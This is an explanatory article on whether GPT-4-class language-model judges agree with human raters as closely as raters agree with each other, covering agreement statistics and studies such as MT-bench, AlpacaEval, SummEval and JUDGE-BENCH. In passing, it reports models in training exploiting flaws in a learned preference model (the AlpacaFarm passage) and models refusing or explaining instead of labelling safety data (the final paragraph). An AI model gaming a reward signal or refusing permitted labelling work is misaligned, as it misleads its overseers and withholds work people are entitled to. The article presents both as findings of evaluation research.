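# Do GPT-4-class judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

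## What a language-model judge does and how agreement is measured

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares outputs, usually text written by other language models. Developers use judges to decide which version of a chatbot is better, rank competing systems and supply feedback for training. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) report that researchers in medicine, psychology and social science also use models to label data, and that many of these studies never check how well the labels match those people would have given.

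The usual justification for using a language model as a judge is a 2023 result in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, seemed to agree with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. If that holds in general, a model can replace a human rater at a fraction of the price. Checking the claim requires first defining what counts as agreement and which people set the standard.

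### Why models grade open-ended output

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with a key, but it can't mark a travel post about Hawaii that way because many different posts would be good. The Hawaii task comes from MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues (2023) built for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper behind the 2023 claim. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference text, and Zheng and colleagues considered them ineffective for questions like these.

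People can grade such answers, but they are slow and have to be paid. The MT-bench raters received $20 for judging 20 questions, or roughly $35 an hour. A judge model can grade thousands of answers and give a written reason for each verdict.

### The forms of judging

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers also matters. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only when both runs favour the same answer, and treat inconsistent results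 as a tie. Showing GPT-4 three worked examples raised its consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

The judge can also score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, which avoids having to compare a rapidly growing number of pairs. This method is worse at picking up small differences in quality, since an answer and a slightly better one may both get an 8. Absolute scores are also likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone changes the judge model.

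The judge can also receive a reference answer, a known good answer to compare with the output. This helps most on questions with right or wrong answers. GPT-4 sometimes misgraded elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. In one test of 20 gradings, it failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times when it first solved the problem itself and the prompt then included that solution as the reference.

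A judge can be given a reference answer for either a pairwise comparison or a single score. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured the effect on single scores. Judges rated each output from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the higher-scoring output in each pair with human labels. Across 11 open models and five test sets, average accuracy rose from 67.8% without a reference to 73.6% with one. Many set-ups add a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges use both a reference answer and a rubric to score a single student's solution. They must catch invalid logic and missing steps and decide how much partial credit to give. Other variants include listwise judging, mentioned in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), in which the judge handles several outputs together, but most of the evidence on human agreement concerns pairs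 and single scores.

### Which models count as GPT-4-class

The label "GPT-4-class" has no official definition. It covers GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and models of about the same ability that followed in 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and the larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights can be downloaded. All are now several generations old.

Claims about GPT-4-class judges still matter, mostly because the original evidence for trusting language-model judges came from these models, as did the grades in a large body of published work. Some researchers also still use them. In 2026, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as its stronger group of judges.

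A newer judge does not necessarily agree more closely with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models re-judge 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the voters less closely than Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model from the same company. Han and Kim point out that Haiku's preferences are therefore closer to those of Arena users, but its verdicts are not necessarily more correct. A strong judge could agree less with people because it is worse at the task, is better at it, or has different tastes.

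### The human baseline

A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is impressive if people agree with each other 80% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time. The human baseline is how well people agree with each other on the same items, measured in the same way as the judge's agreement with them. Researchers compute this baseline in several ways, and the results can differ widely.

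The simplest way to measure human agreement is to compare one person with another and average over all pairs of people. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B on a question. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so the human baseline is 1/3. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people and scores 2/3, twice the human baseline, just by siding with the majority.

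Another way is to compare each person with the majority. In the same example, the majority verdict is A and two of the three people match it, so the baseline rises to 2/3. But each person's own vote helped determine that majority. A stricter version compares each person with the majority of the others. The documentation for GATE, a toolkit for text annotation, gives this method as the alternative to averaging over pairs. In the example, each A voter is compared with one A and one B, and the B voter is compared with two As. If a split counts as half an agreement, the baseline is (½ + ½ + 0)/3, or 1/3 again.

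On MT-bench, excluding ties, two people agreed about 81% of the time, while one person agreed with the majority, which included their own vote, about 90% of the time. A judge with 85% agreement would therefore score higher than people on the first measure but lower on the second.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models' judgments with human annotations on 20 datasets. Where they had several raters per item, they estimated a ceiling by repeatedly drawing single raters' responses and comparing them with the pooled responses of all the raters. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the ceiling for labelling tasks ran from 0.27 on one safety dataset to 1.0 on a dataset of inferential strategies. The level of agreement a model must reach to match people therefore varies widely by task.

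Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. Crowd workers are members of the public who do short paid tasks online, while experts have training in the subject. The distinction is loose; for example, Zheng and colleagues counted their 58 raters as experts, though most were graduate students answering general questions. On graded scores, every model that Bavaresco and colleagues tested tracked non-experts more closely than experts, so a judge might reach the crowd workers' level of agreement and still fall short of the experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts rely on surface features which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field.

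Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, whichever version of the baseline is used. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. The same can happen with a language-model judge and a person.

### Four measures of agreement

**Percent agreement** is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. The table below uses the numbers from a worked example by Artstein and Poesio, but here the raters are a judge and a person who each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail.

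| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Person: fail | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 passes and 50 fails:

Aₒ = (20 + 50) / 100 = 0.70

Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Two raters who guess evenly between two options agree half the time. Allowing ties adds a third option and lowers this to a third, so agreement figures with and without ties are not comparable. Chance agreement is higher when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two raters each pass 95% of answers at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

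**Cohen's kappa** subtracts this luck. It is a chance-corrected measure for two raters:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₑ is the agreement expected if each rater passed answers at random, at their usual rate. In the table, the person passes 40% of answers and the judge 30%, so Aₑ = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. That gives κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35, which means the raters' 70% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level, and negative below it.

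Standard kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale, scores of 4 and 5 from two raters count as much disagreement as scores of 1 and 5.

**Krippendorff's alpha** can count near misses as smaller errors, and it works for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

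α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In the interval form, which suits numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between scores that different raters gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average squared difference between all pairs of scores in the pool, regardless of item. Suppose a person scores three answers 1, 3 and 5, and a judge scores them 2, 3 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so Dₒ = 2/3. The pool of six scores (1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5) contains 15 pairs, whose squared differences add to 60, so Dₑ = 60/15 = 4. Then α = 1 − (2/3)/4 ≈ 0.83.

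The two raters gave the same score to one answer in three, but their differences were small. Treating the scores as labels, so that any mismatch counts as 1, lowers alpha to about 0.29. The gap is smaller in Krippendorff's own example, with four observers and 12 items, where alpha is 0.743 with the scores as labels and 0.849 in the interval form.

These figures are imprecise when the sample is small. Hughes (2021) reanalysed that 12-item example in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on software for the measure, and got a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.00 around the estimate of 0.74. Leaving out one contentious item raised the estimate to 0.86. Any human baseline from a few dozen items rated by two people deserves similar caution.

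**Spearman's rank correlation** ignores the level of the scores and compares only the order in which two raters place the items. With no tied ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a person ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences sum to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Kendall's tau, a related measure, counts pairs of items: in this example the raters order five of the six pairs alike and one differently, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

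Rank correlation compares only the order of scores, so it doesn't detect leniency, a rater's tendency to score the same items higher than others do. If a judge gives every answer exactly one point more than a person does, their Spearman correlation is 1 but their percent agreement is zero. The choice of statistic can therefore change whether a judge appears to agree with people.

### Item level and system level

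All four measures can apply to single outputs, or to whole systems after averaging over many outputs. Item-level agreement is agreement on single outputs, and system-level agreement is agreement on how the systems compare. System-level agreement can be high even when item-level agreement is poor.

Take three systems that have each produced ten answers, which a person and a judge mark as pass or fail:

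| System | Person passes | Judge passes | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| C | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The judge and the person disagree on 14 of the 30 answers, and kappa is only 0.07. But they give each system the same pass rate, because for every answer that the judge failed and the person passed, there is another from the same system that the judge passed and the person failed. Both therefore rank the systems A, B, C, and the system-level rank correlation is 1. This judge would work well for deciding which system to buy, but not for telling a student whether a particular essay passed.

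*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found roughly this pattern in mathematical reasoning. Judges often picked correctly on more than 80% of items. They still made too many errors for any one verdict to be reliable, but they consistently ranked models by task performance.

A judge's errors cancel out in a ranking only if they affect all systems equally. Han and Kim tested this on nine systems, having predicted that judges would reproduce the human ranking even when they disagreed with people on single verdicts. This was true for some judges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the human votes but a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did badly on both, with 0.05 and 0.22. It favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, and averaging does not remove that bias. The median Kendall correlation across the five judges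 was 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold Han and Kim had set. Each battle had only one user's vote, so part of the disagreement behind the low kappas is probably noise in the votes, and there is no measure of agreement between people to compare the judges with.

System-level agreement also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this point about search engines, where the standard evaluation campaigns often compare dozens of systems of widely varying quality. Practitioners more often need to choose among a few good systems, or between two versions of one. A high correlation across a wide range of quality is weak evidence that a judge can tell such similar systems apart.

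### Three views of the claim

Researchers who have compared judges with people hold three positions. Zheng and colleagues hold that strong judges match people, since GPT-4 reached over 80% agreement with human preferences, the same level as between humans. Bavaresco and colleagues hold that judges mostly fall short of the level of agreement between humans, and vary so much from task to task that each use needs its own check against human judgments. The third position is that claims of human-level agreement mean nothing until someone defines "human level". Calderon and colleagues supply much of the argument for this position. They argue that the usual agreement measures have no agreed threshold for replacing people, and they propose a formal test instead.

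## The case that judges match people

A judge can replace a human rater, even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it agrees with people about as often as another person would. People often disagree about open-ended answers, and anyone who hires one rater rather than another already accepts some of that disagreement. The argument for judges is that a good model adds no more disagreement and costs far less. The best-known evidence is Zheng and colleagues' experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

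### The MT-bench experiment

MT-bench's questions have two turns each and cover eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude v1 and three smaller open models, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes in total. Each rater judged at least 20 questions, picking the better of two models' answers or calling a tie.

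GPT-4 judged the same answers by comparing them in pairs and by scoring each one separately, with the higher score counted as a win. Agreement is the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater, or two different raters, gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | GPT-4 (single scores) and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 85% | 81% |
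| Second turn, without ties | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| First turn, with ties | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% | 59% | 67% |

The two rows without ties are the source of the "over 80%" claim. Other results from the study also suggest close agreement. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their own vote. Many of the disagreements were probably close calls. But the study didn't test how raters would react to another person's dissenting judgment, so there is no human figure to compare with the 75%. Zheng and colleagues also voted on some questions themselves. Without ties, GPT-4 matched their first-turn votes 92% of the time, while they matched each other 87% of the time, though on only 31 comparisons.

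The rows with ties are less favourable to GPT-4. Its pairwise verdicts agreed with people three points more often than people agreed with each other on first turns, and one point less often on second turns. Its single scores agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other on both turns. One likely reason is that single scores produce more ties.

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. If every comparison were independent, the difference between 66% and 63% would have a standard error of about two points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same raters and questions recur. Even the four-point lead without ties is less than two standard errors. The gap hardest to attribute to chance is on second turns, where GPT-4's single scores agreed with people 59% of the time and people agreed with each other 67% of the time. The study therefore supports rough equality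 for pairwise judging, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

GPT-4's first-turn agreement with the majority human vote was 85% excluding ties and 67% including them, almost the same as its agreement with single raters. The majority vote might have been a better test, because it removes some of the noise in individual votes, but there were only about 1.6 human votes per comparison (1,343 votes on 821 comparisons), so the "majority" was often one person.

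### Leaving out ties

GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie if it reversed when the answers swapped places, so leaving out ties also leaves out the cases in which GPT-4 contradicted itself. On first turns, this cut the comparisons between GPT-4 and people by 36%, from 1,343 to 859. The comparisons between two people fell by almost the same proportion, from 721 to 479, so on MT-bench the exclusion doesn't obviously favour GPT-4, though it makes the task easier for both GPT-4 and people. The percentages and counts together imply that GPT-4 and a person both called a tie in only about a third of the comparisons where at least one of them did. For two people the share was just over a quarter.

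The exclusion matters more when judges differ in how often they contradict themselves. Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from 2,114 internet addresses:

| Judge on Chatbot Arena | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
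| Claude v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-4's agreement with voters is ten points higher than GPT-3.5's when ties are included, but only four points higher when they are excluded. The lead shrinks because excluding ties drops nearly half of GPT-3.5's verdicts, including those it reversed when the order of the answers changed. The remaining cases, in which GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in both orders and the voter had a preference, are mostly easy. GPT-3.5's 83% agreement on them is slightly above the 81% that people reached with each other on MT-bench. The Arena data has no human baseline of its own and the MT-bench questions were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but a test on which GPT-3.5 does this well can't be very demanding.

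### Correcting for chance

Zheng and colleagues printed the agreement that guessing would produce, 50% without ties and 33% with them, beside their results. These baselines allow a correction of the same form as kappa's, where A is the observed agreement and R is the random baseline:

corrected agreement = (A − R) / (1 − R)

For GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on first turns, with ties, this gives (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.49. The other first-turn figures convert as follows:

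| First turn | GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | GPT-4 (single scores) and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| With ties | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The correction subtracts the same baseline from every figure within a row, so it can't change their order. It does show that the human standard was modest, since two raters got less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement when ties were included. The corrected values assume that a guesser picks every verdict equally often, which real raters don't, so they aren't Cohen's kappas.

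*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested whether judges agree with themselves. Three newer open models each judged MT-bench answers three times, with the same prompt and settings. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.563 across the three runs for Qwen3-32B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. MT-bench has no repeat votes from the same person, so it isn't clear whether people are more consistent.

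### Easy and hard pairs

Agreement also depends on how much the models being compared differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of models, excluding ties. It rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for pairs in which one model was far better.

The overall figure of 85% therefore depends partly on which six models were in the study. Five of the 15 possible pairings include LLaMA-13B, which won 15% of its writing comparisons and 2% of its coding comparisons. If the six models had been about equally strong, GPT-4's figure would have been lower. The human figure would probably have fallen too, since people also find lopsided pairs easier to judge. Zheng and colleagues broke down only GPT-4's agreement with people by how evenly matched the models were, so their breakdown doesn't show whether GPT-4 does worse than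 people on close pairs.

### AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

Two related projects from the same period used crowd workers instead of graduate students and chose a baseline that is easier to defend. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator that replaces human feedback with model feedback, so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. The team gave a qualifying test to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and recruited 16 of them. The workers had to choose one of two answers, with no ties.

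The simulator's evaluator, a pool of 13 model-and-prompt combinations, agreed with the majority vote of three workers 65% of the time. A worker whose own vote was not counted in that majority agreed with it 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt agreed with it 68% of the time. A thousand verdicts cost $12 from the pool and $300 from the workers.

*AlpacaEval*, an automatic test of chatbots that grew out of this work, repeated the exercise with about 650 instructions and four workers on each. According to its documentation, the developers compared each worker's vote with the majority of the other three and scored the judges the same way. Single workers agreed with that majority 65.7% of the time, and the recommended GPT-4 judge agreed 69.2% of the time. This is fairer than comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between pairs of people, because the judge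 and the worker are both measured against the same kind of majority.

GPT-4's lead comes from its consistency. A single worker departs from the majority of the others about 34% of the time, while a single GPT-4 verdict departs from the majority of GPT-4's other verdicts on the same item about 15% of the time. This supports using GPT-4 when there is only money for one vote per item, since one person's vote is noisy. But GPT-4's most common verdict still differs from the workers' most common verdict on 28% of items. Repeating the GPT-4 judgment will not remove that disagreement, whereas adding more people brings the result closer to what people in general prefer.

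The judge's steadiness made the simulator less realistic. When researchers train a model against a learned imitation of human preferences, its answers improve for a while and then get worse as it starts to exploit flaws in the imitation. Dubois and colleagues saw this decline with human feedback but not with feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt, which would have led a researcher to train for too long. To reproduce the human pattern, they had to mix several simulated raters and flip a quarter of the verdicts at random. A GPT-4 judge could thus agree with people as often as a person did and still be a poor substitute for them in training experiments.

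In the *AlpacaEval* figures, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points less than a person did. When people agree with each other this little, a judge can come close to their level without understanding the answers. But the rule is poor at ranking systems. Its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. The documentation warns that nine models are too few for a reliable correlation, but the gap is large.

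Rankings are still the best evidence for this family of judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted for answer length, which raised the correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But *AlpacaEval* advises against replacing people with the judge in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### Checks on newer judges

The evidence for judges now extends beyond GPT-4-class models. Researchers who build a new test in 2026 often compare its judge with a few human raters, and several have also found that the judge agrees with the raters about as well as the raters agree with each other.

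*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or claiming human feelings. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply breaks a given rule. Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people, and 0.76 between one person and another. The kappas for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. On the same replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well as a judge, with a kappa of 0.72, while GPT-5.4 did worse, with 0.60.

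A second study by Huang and colleagues used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. Agreement among people was almost unchanged at 0.73, but the judges' agreement with people fell more, to 0.65 for Claude, 0.59 for Gemini and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. On flattery, Claude agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. On emotional expression, the figures were 92.5% and 85%. These figures for single rules are rough because each rule had only 20 replies, but the overall result supports the judges less than the first study did. Huang and colleagues had also rewritten their rules repeatedly until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, so the rules suited Claude better than the other two judges.

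The closest match comes from a test of reasoning about graphs, meaning networks of points and links. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write problems and score them from 1 to 5 for clarity, naturalness, suitability of the graph and uniqueness of the answer. Two computer science students scored 20 of the problems without seeing the model's scores or each other's. Weighted kappa was 0.887 between the judge and one student, 0.880 between the judge and the other, and 0.903 between the students.

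These numbers are so high partly because of the weighting, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a 1 against a 5. Unweighted kappa was 0.84 between the students, and 0.84 and 0.77 between the judge and each student. Pooling the four criteria also raises the numbers. On naturalness, the most subjective criterion, weighted kappa between the students was only 0.58. The judge agreed with each student slightly better than that (0.60 and 0.70), but 20 problems are too few to conclude much from the difference.

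*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (October 2026) reports a much larger check. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether a passage from a climate paper supports a short factual statement that another model had extracted from it, and three people did the same for 1,000 statements. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.640 and 0.700, and the people's kappa with each other was between 0.616 and 0.689. The judge also agreed with the majority of the three people 97.7% of the time, but high agreement was likely even by chance, because one verdict must have been far more common than the other. The reported kappa of 0.798 with the majority implies that random verdicts, given at the same rates as the real ones, would have matched on about 89% of the statements.

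| Check | Judge | Items | Judge and people (kappa) | People with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first study | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 replies | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, second study | Claude Opus 4.6 | 180 replies | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20 problems, four scores each | 0.88–0.89 (weighted) | 0.90 (weighted) |
| *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000 statements | 0.64–0.70 | 0.62–0.69 |

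### Small checks by interested researchers

The obvious objection is that researchers who build a test around a judge need the judge to agree with people, because the test fails if it doesn't. They also choose the sample, the raters and the statistic, and the sample is often tiny.

Some of the checks are weak. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw the judge's scores and reasoning on ten cases and marked 97.5% of them as reasonable. But this measures whether people accept a verdict they have already read, and they might have accepted a different one. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that experts agreed with its judge on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%) and compares this with a human baseline of 64.7% from another study of related judgments. With 32 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%, and a baseline from different items can't show whether the judge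 matched these experts.

Other researchers compare how well the judge agrees with the majority vote to how well pairs of people agree with each other. On 30 questions, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that judges agreed with the majority better than people agreed with each other. The comparison isn't symmetric, as the paper notes, because a majority is less noisy than one person. The same caution applies to the high kappas in *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity. As judges, GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.857 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.868 against the majority of three annotators, on nearly 1,000 responses each.

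Published checks may also be unrepresentative. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a language-model judge, but only 16% explicitly compared a judge with people. Nobody knows how well the unchecked judges would have agreed with people, or how many researchers tried a judge, found that it disagreed with people and left it out.

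Defenders of judges can reply that the result recurs across tasks as different as chat answers, rules about flattery, graph problems and climate statements, with judges from four companies, so one lucky sample can't explain it. The climate check is also large, and it tested the judge and the people on the same items with the same statistic. Researchers also sometimes report results that don't suit them. *ProactBench* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of only about 0.50 between its GPT-5.4 judge and crowd workers, and states that the judge is not interchangeable with people. It claims only that the judge is good enough for comparing average pass rates.

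Good results across many tasks do more to address the complaint about small samples than the one about selection, since they would also appear if researchers mostly published the checks that went well. Testing many judges at once and reporting every result is a better guard against selection. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this with 54 models, comparing each model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. It classed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B as human-like, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-chat fell short. Some GPT-4-class models evidently could reach human-level agreement on that material, but being well known or newer did not guarantee it.

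That makes it risky to rely on someone else's validation, even a good one. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't use agreement figures to justify replacing people at all. It proposes that the judge rate every item and people rate a planned sample, which is used to correct the judge's errors in the overall estimate. More of the human ratings go to the kinds of item on which the judge predicts people poorly. A judge that agrees closely with people still reduces the number of human ratings needed, but the result no longer depends on the judge being as good as a person.

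## The case that judges fall short and vary by task

Researchers who think judges fall short mostly accept the MT-bench figures but dispute what others infer from them. GPT-4 matched graduate students on general chat questions, with answers from six models of very different quality. That is weak evidence of how well it would grade news summaries, translations or medical advice. They add that a judge's mistakes tend to favour the first answer, the longer answer or a pass, so it can agree with people on most items and still get the overall result wrong.

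### One set of summaries, two verdicts

Much of the early evidence comes from SummEval, a collection of 1,200 news summaries. Twelve systems each summarised the same 100 articles, and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Shen, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score the same summaries for *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a sentence of reasoning and then a score, and the researchers compared that score with the experts' average.

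| Quality | Spearman correlation between GPT-4 and experts | GPT-4's average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.43 | 4.35 | 3.35 |
| Consistency | 0.56 | 4.68 | 4.55 |
| Fluency | 0.50 | 4.29 | 4.61 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4's scores as overly generous. That is true of coherence and relevance, where it scored about a point higher than the experts, but it was stricter than them on fluency. In their most extreme example, GPT-4 gave all 100 of one system's summaries full marks for consistency, though the experts also gave that system 4.96 out of 5. A clearer fault is that GPT-4 sometimes lowered a summary's score for one quality because of a flaw in another. It gave one summary 1 out of 5 for fluency because the summary was a single sentence with too little information.

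GPT-4 was fairly good at telling which of two systems was better. Averaged over the four qualities, it picked the same winner as the experts in 56 of 66 pairs of systems. But on the 11 pairs closest in quality, it matched them on only 6.75, compared with 3.67 expected from guessing.

Shen and colleagues were most worried that GPT-4 agreed less with the experts as the summaries improved. For each of 12 systems, they measured the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the experts' scores on the system's 100 summaries, then compared that correlation with the system's quality. On relevance, the correlation fell almost without exception as quality rose (Spearman correlation of −0.96), and on fluency it fell nearly as steadily (−0.84). The correlation between GPT-4's relevance scores and the experts' was 0.50 for the weakest system and 0.005 for Pegasus, one of the best.

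Some of this fall would happen with any judge. The experts gave the best systems about 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, which leaves few differences to detect. Relevance is a better test, because the experts gave the top three systems only about 4.25. GPT-4 gave those three at least 4.95, so nearly all its scores were 5s and could hardly track differences in the experts' scores. These high scores probably explain much of the fall. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that twelve systems are a small sample.

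Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, tested GPT-4 on the same summaries and presented the result as a success. GPT-4 receives the task and the criteria, writes its own evaluation steps, and then fills in a form with a score. The team ran it 20 times per summary and averaged the scores, which allows values such as 3.6 and avoids many ties. They reported an average Spearman correlation with the experts of 0.514, but their figures for the four qualities average 0.536, so the printed average seems slightly too low. Shen and colleagues' four correlations average 0.48, so the two teams found similar levels of agreement.

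The two teams interpreted the result differently because they compared GPT-4 with different things. Liu and colleagues compared it with other automatic metrics. The word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 reached a correlation of 0.192, and the best earlier metric reached 0.474. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 beat most older metrics, but they asked whether it could replace the experts. A correlation of about 0.5 leaves most of the variation in the experts' rankings unexplained.

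Neither team compared its correlations with a human baseline, such as how well one expert's scores correlate with the average of the other two. Shen and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.713 between the experts, which isn't comparable with a rank correlation. The SummEval results therefore show that GPT-4 was a better metric than its predecessors, but not whether it was a worse rater than an expert.

### JUDGE-BENCH

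Bavaresco and colleagues did estimate a human ceiling for some of their 20 datasets. The whole collection, called JUDGE-BENCH, contains over 70,000 items, and the models they tested include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. The models mostly received the instructions that the human raters had received, plus an order not to explain their answers. GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28 on labelling tasks, and its average Spearman correlation was 0.50 on graded ones. These averages hide very large differences:

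| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Inferential strategies | Kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies (Topical Chat, labels) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
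| Safety (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On recipes, GPT-4o tracked the pooled human scores better than a typical single rater did. On the safety dataset, it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to the models' guardrails, because many models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a label.

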